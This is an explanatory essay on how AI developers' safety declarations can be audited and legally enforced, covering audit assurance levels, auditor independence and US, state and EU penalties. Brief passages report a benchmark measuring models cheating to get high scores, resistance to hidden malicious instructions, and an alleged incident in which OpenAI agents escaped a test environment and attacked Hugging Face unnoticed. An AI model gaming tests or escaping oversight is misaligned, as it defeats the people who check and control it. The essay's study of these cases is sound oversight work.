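Self-assessment works better as a way for a company to find its own faults than as proof for outsiders. When contractors first had to post their scores, they did not have to reach a minimum. A guide from DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, emphasized that they did not need a perfect score to meet the posting requirement.

Many contractors admitted to serious gaps. In the 2026 survey that Cybersecurity Dive covered, the average self-score was 51, so a typical company had marked itself down by 59 points. Those scores could still be too generous, but the companies had at least identified many things to fix.

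There is also evidence that companies improve after they report their own failures. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied companies that had voluntarily disclosed environmental violations to the EPA, which reduces penalties for companies that find and correct their own violations. These companies went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Because they chose to disclose, they may have been unusually willing to improve. Their reports also affected their penalties, but the EPA rewarded them for admitting faults, unlike Medicare's star ratings, which rewarded nursing homes for hiding them.

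AI developers could use self-assessment in the same way. For example, Anthropic has publicly admitted shortcomings in its roadmap goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It might have admitted less if it had lost a contract each time.

### A developer that must judge whether it meets Level 2

Suppose a developer wants to declare Level 2 on the invented scale. It has tested its latest model and published the results, as anyone can confirm. It must also protect the model's weights to a stated standard, which outsiders cannot easily check. The security team decides that the company meets 41 of the standard's 50 requirements and fails six, and is unsure about the other three.

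The three doubtful requirements are unclearly worded. One might call for strict access controls on "all copies of the weights" without specifying whether this includes a compressed version that researchers use for experiments. The developer should ask whoever wrote the standard, who should publish the answer so that every company applies the same rule. If the developer turns out to meet two of the three, its total rises to 43.

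The team could still be overconfident about the 43 requirements it marked as met. Before declaring anything, the developer could ask people who did not build the defences to try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights. If they succeed and show that four of those requirements were not met, the total falls to 39. The lower score is disappointing, but the company learns about the weaknesses before an attacker does.

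The company now knows that it does not meet Level 2. If its chief executive declares Level 2 anyway to win a government contract, the false claim is deliberate, and neither better guidance nor another trial attack would have prevented it. An auditor who could see the dated results would have a good chance of catching it, unless the company had chosen one who would overlook them. A chief executive who expects bad news might instead cancel the trial attack and declare Level 2 based on the original estimate. The scheme could discourage this by requiring every company to run the trial before it declares a level.

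The developer also needs an honest alternative. It could declare Level 1 and add that it meets 39 of the 50 security requirements for Level 2, with a date for fixing the rest. It should show the details of the 11 gaps to an auditor but otherwise keep them private, since they would help an attacker. Customers would have to give the developer some credit for this. If they prefer a rival that claims Level 2 without evidence, the developer will have less reason to look for its own faults next time.

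## How outside verifiers can check a declared level

Outsiders can check a declared level using what the company publishes and the models it sells, or by getting access to its records, systems and staff. Public material is cheaper to use and needs no permission. But outsiders can learn little from it about how well a company guards its model weights or how it decides when to release a model, both of which are central to the invented Level 3.

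### Grading companies without access

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used public data and information from the companies to grade six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
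- existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity as a whole
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received an A in any area. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts knew less about them. A low grade could therefore reflect poor practice, failure to answer the survey, or both.

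Mistral came last and objected that the Index does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. The objection is fair for some precautions, since a promise to protect model weights makes no sense for a company that publishes them. But testing for dangerous abilities before release matters even more for such a company, because it cannot take the weights back.

The grades reflect what the experts consider good practice, not whether a company kept its own promises. They also combine very different things. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) notes that Anthropic led five of the six areas while the same experts criticised its "questionable military engagements". When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a reported link between the company's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran, he said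 he did not know how the system had been used. An outside rater is unlikely to discover what the company itself does not know.

#### Tiers that require a record of action

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries, but raters could adapt its method to companies. Its researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator.

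The researchers did not assume that a country had carried out a rule just because it had adopted one. On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches Tier A only if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident. Six of the 24 countries reached Tier A or S.

The method is less strict on disclosure. A country can reach Tier A with a disclosure law, company transparency reports and official guidance, even if no regulator has ever enforced the law. Ten countries reached Tier A or S on that indicator.

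A rater could grade developers' promises to delay unsafe releases in the same way, giving a B for a written policy and an A for a documented delay. Companies then couldn't earn the top grade with a well-written document alone. However, a company that had always met its security standard couldn't score above a B, because it would never have had a reason to delay.

The researchers recorded "No" when they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and warned that an arrangement might exist anyway. They also declined to combine the tiers into an overall ranking. People who grade AI companies could copy both of these sensible choices.

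#### What public evidence cannot show

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch day.

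If these companies had declared Level 2 on the invented scale, the count would show that they had broken the promise to publish results for nearly every model. It would not show whether they had broken the Level 1 promise to test their models, because they could have tested them privately.

Outsiders can also run their own tests on publicly available models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a high score without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It is therefore hard to grade a company from the results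 of its individual models.

Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests, though an Nvidia model had the worst result for hidden instructions.

Tests like these can contradict a developer's claims about a product, but they do not cover the developer's data centres or the models it uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A verifier has to see the original records to find this out.

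### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditors who have that access. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | One AI system and the decisions about it | Some honest errors, but probably not deliberate deception |
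| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; test logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | More errors, and some mismatches between records and practice, but fraud could still escape |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | The whole company | Subtle errors and many attempts to deceive |
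| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and management | The whole company | Any deception large enough to matter |

Suppose a company gives its auditor a safer version of a model than the one it sells. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's written assurances and might not notice. At AAL-2, the auditor can compare statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. The company might also be hiding a more dangerous model that it has never released. An AAL-3 auditor could look for it by accounting in detail for the company's computing power, since training a large model uses a lot of it. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be falsifying those records too, and looks for ways to verify them independently.

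The paper recommends that developers of advanced AI start with AAL-1, and that those with the most capable models aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so some of them could benefit if companies followed its advice. But they are unusually frank that today's audits could miss a determined fraud.

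An assurance level measures how thoroughly a company was audited, not how much it promised. One company might declare Level 3 on the invented scale after an AAL-1 audit, while another declares Level 1 after an AAL-2 audit. The first company promises more, but outsiders have better evidence about the second. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Customers therefore need to know the declared level, the assurance level and what the auditor found.

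### An audit of the invented Level 3

Suppose a developer declares Level 3 and tells its auditor that it released six models in the past year. The auditor first has to check that number. Developers often have special versions for particular customers, experimental versions for their own staff, and smaller versions of their main product. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor can examine a well-protected flagship model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The auditor compares the developer's list with its computing records and customer contracts, and finds a seventh model made for one large client.

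The auditor then checks each promise for all seven:

| Promise | Documents | Systems | Staff | Past release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous capabilities before release (Level 1) | Test plans and dated results | Test logs and the released model, to repeat a sample of tests | The people who ran the tests | Did testing finish before each release? |
| Publish the results (Level 2) | Internal reports alongside the published versions | The database of all tests, including abandoned ones | The people who edited the public reports | Did the developer leave out bad results? |
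| Protect the weights to a stated standard (Level 2) | The standard, past security reviews and records of incidents | Access logs, storage and backups, and an attempted theft of a dummy file | Security engineers and researchers who handle the weights | Did each model meet the standard on its release date? |
| Delay release if it has not met the standard (Level 3) | Release policy, meeting minutes and messages about launch dates | The software that approves a release | The head of security and whoever can overrule them | What happened each time a model missed the standard? |

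For the Level 1 promise, the auditor must also check that the developer tested the model it actually released. A developer could test a model with strict filters and loosen them a week later, or test it without internet access and add access afterwards. The developer of the seventh model had tested the original version but not the one it altered for its client, so it broke the Level 1 promise, perhaps without realising it.

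The auditor also needs to check the risk level, because the security standard is stricter for more dangerous models. The auditor can give the ambiguous test results to experts who do not know the launch date and ask them to grade the model's risk. If they rate it high-risk and the developer rated it low-risk, the developer may have applied too weak a standard.

#### The promise that needs a missed standard

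Records of the Level 3 promise are useful only for releases where the developer had missed its standard. Suppose that five of the seven models met it on their planned release dates. The other two did not:

- **March.** The security team found two unmet requirements. The developer fixed them and released the model three weeks late.
- **August.** The team found one unmet requirement. The day before launch, a manager reclassified it as "advisory", and the model went out on time.

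The developer kept its promise in March and broke it in August, unless the manager had a good security reason for the change. The auditor can't learn from the other five releases whether the developer would accept a delay.

If all seven models had met the standard, nobody could say whether the developer would delay a release that didn't. The auditor could still look for signs that it might not, such as managers losing their bonuses if a launch is late, or a delivery date promised to a customer with no exception for security problems. The auditor could also ask the developer to run a drill in which the security team reports a serious fault shortly before a launch. But a drill costs the developer far less than a real delay, so the audit report should describe the promise as "not yet tested".

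One real delay is useful but inconclusive evidence. Suppose a strict developer always delays a release that misses the standard, while a lax one does so 30% of the time, perhaps when the launch is not very important. If an outsider initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be strict or lax, one delay raises the probability that it is strict to 77%, and a second raises it to 92%. One release despite a miss reduces the probability to zero, so the August decision matters more than the one in March.

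### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who finds the August decision still has to be willing to report it. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose next year's contract by writing a critical report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator had to approve the auditors, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid them directly.

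The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. They randomly selected about half to follow new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
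4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period reported more honestly under the new ones.

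Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

This is much better evidence than most studies of voluntary programmes offer, because factories were randomly assigned to the new rules. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so it is unclear precisely how much each one contributed. The factories also faced a regulator that could close them down, and honest reports about AI might have less effect if nobody acted on them. Soot is also much easier to measure objectively than an AI company's safety.

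#### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

The experiment suggests that an AI developer should pay for its audit but not choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. All developers in a scheme could pay into a fund run by a government or an independent body, which would assign and pay the auditors. With only a few qualified firms, the body could choose at random among those with the right skills and no recent business with the developer.

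A second team should also recheck part of the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a developer on five of 50 security requirements, and the second team rechecks ten of the 50 at random. If the second team makes no mistakes, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. An auditor who expects a recheck would have to weigh the developer's goodwill against a substantial risk of being caught.

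*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before taking a job at a company they audited. It recommends a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Accreditation alone might not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had official approval while they reported false results.

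### Requiring more proof at higher levels

Thorough audits are expensive, so a scheme could reserve them for companies that claim the most. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency took this approach in its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which it launched in 2020 for smart home devices such as cameras and door locks. The scheme has four levels:

1. The manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as receiving software updates and not sharing one default password with every other unit.
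2. The manufacturer also declares that it considered security throughout the design and development of the device.
3. An approved laboratory also examines the device's software for known weaknesses.
4. An approved laboratory also tries to break into the device.

A manufacturer can reach the lower two levels largely through its own declaration, but the higher levels require outside testing. The label therefore combines a commitment level with an assurance level. Shoppers have only one number to understand, and no manufacturer can claim the top level just by announcing it. But a very secure device may stay at Level 2 because its maker cannot afford laboratory testing.

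An AI scheme could accept a company's own declaration for the hypothetical Level 1 if the company supplied dated test records. It could require an AAL-1 audit and a separate security inspection for Level 2, and an AAL-2 audit that covers past release decisions for Level 3.

But a company with a very dangerous model could then avoid auditors by declaring only Level 1. This loophole matters less for smart light bulbs, because buyers who want more security can choose another brand, but an unsafe AI model could harm people who never bought it. The minimum proof required should therefore also depend on how dangerous the company's models are, just as the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification depends on how sensitive a contractor's information is. Singapore made a similar exception for Wi-Fi routers, which must reach at least Level 1 because an insecure router puts every other device in the home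 at risk.

### What AI companies had agreed to by December 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to verify whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, calls these evaluators embedded because they would work inside the company. Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI also backed a bill in Congress that would require them.

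An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting at which a manager reclassifies a security fault, instead of looking for traces of it months later. That would be particularly useful for Level 3, where the decision to delay may depend on a few conversations just before a launch. But an evaluator with the same access as a typical engineer might never see the security logs. Evaluators can also become friends with the people they work with every day, which makes it harder to write a critical report. Regularly replacing the evaluators and letting them publish findings without the company's approval would reduce this risk.

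#### An industry standards body

Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

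Such a body could use the same tests for every company and prevent companies from choosing their own testers. Its independence would depend on who funded and ran it, since a body controlled by three developers might hesitate to fail one of them. In the American model, stockbrokers generally have to join the authority by law to do business with the public, and a government agency supervises it. A developer could leave a voluntary AI body after a bad result.

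Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese developers should test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and a strong motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But a rival might exaggerate a fault, or agree to overlook one in return for the same favour, so someone who competes with neither company would need to check its findings.

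#### Auditors under the Joint Commitment

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. A Reuters report on their 3 December meeting with White House officials, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, did not name any auditors.

Each company can choose its own auditor, who does not need a government licence. Londono considers this an advantage because it avoids the problems of government-run licensing and leaves room to adapt. Flexibility is valuable while testing methods are still developing, but it does not require letting companies choose their auditors, since an independent body could also assign unlicensed ones. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry about the current arrangement, in which an auditor's income depends on the company it judges.

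Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but nobody had the job of checking the auditors under the Joint Commitment. When the companies announce their auditors, outsiders should ask who selected them, how much access they have, whether they can publish a critical report, and whether anyone will repeat their tests.

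Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants common measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the fault. Still, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems that developers addressed before releasing their models.

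### Objections to outside audits

#### Secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to protect their information. At least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says there have probably been others. An auditor who copied a company's security plans onto a laptop would give thieves another target.

The paper suggests that a few members of the audit team could visit the company's premises to read its most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report, and the public could see a summary. Banks and manufacturers already show confidential records to financial auditors on similar terms.

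The World Internet Conference recommends exploring technical methods that would reveal less. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a tamper-resistant record of the software it is running. This might let an auditor confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that a company was running an approved model. Such methods would do little to explain why a manager approved a release, so auditors would still need to interview staff and read messages.

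When much of the evidence is secret, as in METR's review of Anthropic, the public has to trust the auditor. The summary should at least describe what the auditor could not see, so that readers can decide how far to rely on the findings. A company that refuses access to its security logs should not be able to advertise a clean security audit.

#### Cost

Audit costs matter much more to small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but half of it if it is $10 million. Few small companies build the most capable models, so a scheme could exempt most of them from the most thorough audits without losing much.

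A central fund could also charge companies in proportion to their revenue. If three developers earn $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion, and their audits cost $8 million in total, they would pay $6 million, $1.8 million and $200,000. The largest company might object to subsidising its rivals, but it would benefit from their audits, because a serious accident at any one of them could damage public trust in the whole industry.

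If audits are voluntary, careful companies may pay for them while careless ones save the money. Customers can offset this by preferring audited developers, but only if they can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Publishing the assurance level would help them tell the difference.

#### The shortage of auditors

Few people understand both advanced AI and professional auditing, and AI developers want to hire many of them. The Pentagon also had too few firms to certify its contractors, but it had tens of thousands of contractors to cover, whereas perhaps a dozen developers make the most capable AI models.

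Suppose a thorough audit takes eight people six months, or four person-years. Auditing 12 developers this way every year would take 48 person-years. If only the four most advanced developers received the thorough audit, and the other eight received one that took three people one month, the total would fall to 18. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a scheme could start with a few dozen specialists.

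Not all of those specialists would need to be AI experts. A lead auditor could hire an existing security firm to try to steal the dummy file, and an accountant to compare release dates with meeting minutes. Software could monitor changes to a model's filters between visits. People who can judge whether a company's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good would be the hardest to find, so a scheme should use them for that and leave the paperwork to others.

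## How regulators can penalise a false declaration

An auditor who discovers that a company released a model it had promised to delay can report this, but cannot penalise the company. A government can do so in three ways. It can treat the promise as a deceptive statement to the public, sue over a false claim that won the company public money, or pass a law that requires the company to follow its own published policy.

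### Deceptive statements to the public

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The developer that declared Level 3 on the invented scale released a model in August after a manager reclassified an unmet security requirement as "advisory". To penalise it, the FTC would have to show that customers understood Level 3 as a promise to delay, that the model missed the standard, and that customers cared about the promise. The last point could be the hardest to prove. A bank might choose its AI supplier partly on security, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably does not, and the people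 a stolen model would harm may never have read the promise.

A vague promise makes the case much harder to prove. If the company had claimed only to have "robust controls", the FTC would first have to establish what a reasonable customer took "robust" to mean. Courts usually dismiss very general boasts as sales talk that nobody relies on.

The FTC has already used the law against deceptive practices on companies that assessed their own compliance. For years, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they declared annually that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but a false declaration was deceptive, and the FTC brought dozens of cases. Many were against companies that claimed to be members after their membership had lapsed or without ever completing the paperwork. The FTC could prove these cases by checking a register, whereas proving that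 a genuine member mishandled data takes much more work.

Companies that check declarations can also be liable. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, agreed to pay $200,000 in 2014 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. An AI auditor that advertised thorough inspections but carried out superficial ones could face a similar case.

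The FTC's main weakness is that it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer might therefore face only legal fees, bad publicity and years of supervision for a first false declaration.

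#### Whether the Joint Commitment opens this route

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Londono argues in a commentary for the Cato Institute that the commitment may not need one, because the companies made their promises publicly and the FTC could punish those that break them.

Regulators could plausibly penalise false declarations about some of the promises. A company that told customers it had hired an independent auditor when it had not would be making a false statement of fact. A false promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to penalise, and Londono asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust. He also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government might punish companies in other ways, such as through export controls. He worries that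 the lack of limits gives the executive branch too much discretion.

It is also unclear whether the administration wants the FTC to do this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and left out the FTC. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's AI task force, which agreed the Joint Commitment's deadlines with the companies. He should know quickly if a company misses one, though he might hesitate to sue over an arrangement that his task force oversees.

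#### The FTC's inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). In a deception case, investigators can compare what a company told customers in its marketing materials with what its own records show.

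On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC has therefore not yet used the inquiry to test whether a broken safety pledge counts as deception.

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October under state consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled users about how adequately it had tested ChatGPT for safety, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arkansas also wants to restrict OpenAI's testing of advanced models until it has better safeguards,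 according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

California's lawsuit of 16 November relates more closely to safety pledges. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

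A promise of "constant oversight" is much easier for a regulator to challenge than one of "robust controls". If OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company before anyone at OpenAI noticed, a court can understand why the state calls the assurance false. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations in any of these cases.

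California can seek money for a first offence, which the FTC usually cannot. Its unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Ten misleading web pages would bring at most $25,000 if the court counted each page once, but up to $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who saw them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state objects to.

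The lawsuit's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. This claim concerns the danger to the public, not what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had never made a safety pledge could face it too.

### False claims to win government contracts

The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover money from anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get paid from public funds. The government has to prove that the statement was false, that the company knew this, that the statement was material to the decision to pay, and that it led to a claim for federal money.

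"Knew" here also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A chief executive who cancels a trial attack on the company's systems because the result might be embarrassing, and then certifies that the systems are secure, could be liable even if they never learned that the systems were insecure.

A company that loses pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose a government agency pays $10 million for an AI service because the developer certified that it met Level 2, and a court decides that the less secure service was worth only $8 million. The damages are $2 million, so the developer owes $6 million plus the penalties.

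Under the Act, a whistleblower who brings a successful case also generally receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, or $900,000 to $1.8 million in this example. The prospect of a reward makes false declarations easier to detect. If it doubled each employee's chance of reporting in the earlier example of 200 employees, the chance of at least one report would rise from 87% to 98%.

#### What contractors have paid

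Several defence contractors and universities have settled cases over their cybersecurity claims:

| Organisation | Year | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules |
| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls and misstated when it would have them |
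| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | It left a score of 104 in place after a consultant had calculated −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | It used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | It submitted a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not really exist |

Whistleblowers started all five cases. The $13 million settlement of 2026 over allegedly inaccurate assessments was larger than any of them.

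These amounts are small for large companies. Raytheon's parent has about $80 billion in annual revenue, so $8.4 million is roughly an hour's worth. They matter more to a small contractor, and either kind of company may lose future contracts because of the publicity. Settlements do not show how often contractors make false claims, or how many cases the government could win at trial.

#### When the requirement is unclear

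A vague requirement helps the company less here than under deception law. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the US Supreme Court ruled that the test is what a company believed when it made its claim, so a company cannot escape by having its lawyers find a reasonable interpretation of the requirement afterwards.

Suppose a developer's security team writes in an email that the company probably fails a requirement covering "all copies of the weights", because researchers keep a compressed copy on an ordinary server. If the company then certifies that it meets the requirement, the email is evidence against the company, even if the requirement could be read to exclude compressed copies. Unfortunately, this gives managers a reason to discourage such emails.

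Ambiguity can still help the company, because it is hard to prove that it failed a requirement whose meaning is unclear. A court may also conclude that the requirement was not material if an agency keeps paying after it learns of a failure.

The Act would not cover most AI safety pledges as they stand, because nobody pays a company for signing them. An agency could change this by writing a commitment level into its contracts and requiring developers to certify that they meet it. A developer could then owe damages for a certification it knew was false, although the pledge would remain voluntary for companies that did not want the contract.

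### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

#### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. As the legislature passed it, the law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, which can take several forms:

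- The company does not comply with its own framework.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or about how it manages catastrophic risks.
- It fails to publish a required document or report a serious safety incident.

The attorney general can prove a violation by showing that a company's framework promised to delay an insecure model and that the company released one. The attorney general does not have to show that customers relied on the framework or that the state paid for anything. The law excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but not failures to follow the framework.

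The company still writes the framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights, but largely lets the company decide how strict to be. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss its own security standard could therefore lower the standard beforehand.

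In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without some safeguards that its framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company is well placed to explain what it meant by a rule it wrote, so a regulator needs wording that clearly rules out the company's interpretation.

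Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not automatically violate the compliance framework. But a false statement about managing catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53 wherever the company made it.

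When California sued OpenAI in November, the title page of its complaint listed the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53, because unfair competition claims can be based on breaches of other laws. Penalties under the unfair competition law could also be much larger than those under SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations.

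#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators, the state can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Penalties of this size may not deter much. In the earlier example of two rivals, a company that delayed alone lost $200 million of business, far more than even a $3 million penalty. These laws may work better by forcing companies to disclose facts that customers, investors and other regulators can act on.

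Regulators will find more facts if somebody checks the company's account. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Until then, state officials will depend mainly on whistleblowers, incident reports and the companies' own documents. California's register of AI auditors could help companies and officials find one, but its value depends on who can join and what gets an auditor removed.

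#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have an extra year to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

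Before it can fine a provider, the Commission has to show that the provider broke the AI Act intentionally or negligently, refused to cooperate, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A provider that falsely claimed in such a response that it tested every model before release could therefore be fined for the false claim as well as for any missing test.

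The maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of €30 billion is €900 million. If a false declaration would save the provider €200 million, the maximum fine would deter it as long as it thought the chance of having to pay was at least 22%.

Signing the EU Code of Practice does not change a provider's duties under the Act, but it changes how the provider can show that it meets them:

- **A signatory** can point to the Code's measures, and the Commission concentrates on whether it follows them. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.
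- **A provider that has not signed**, such as Meta, has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

Vague wording helps a provider less here, because the Commission can reject the provider's explanation of its own criteria. Signatories are also not guaranteed to pass, since the Code does not give them a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

#### Federal bills

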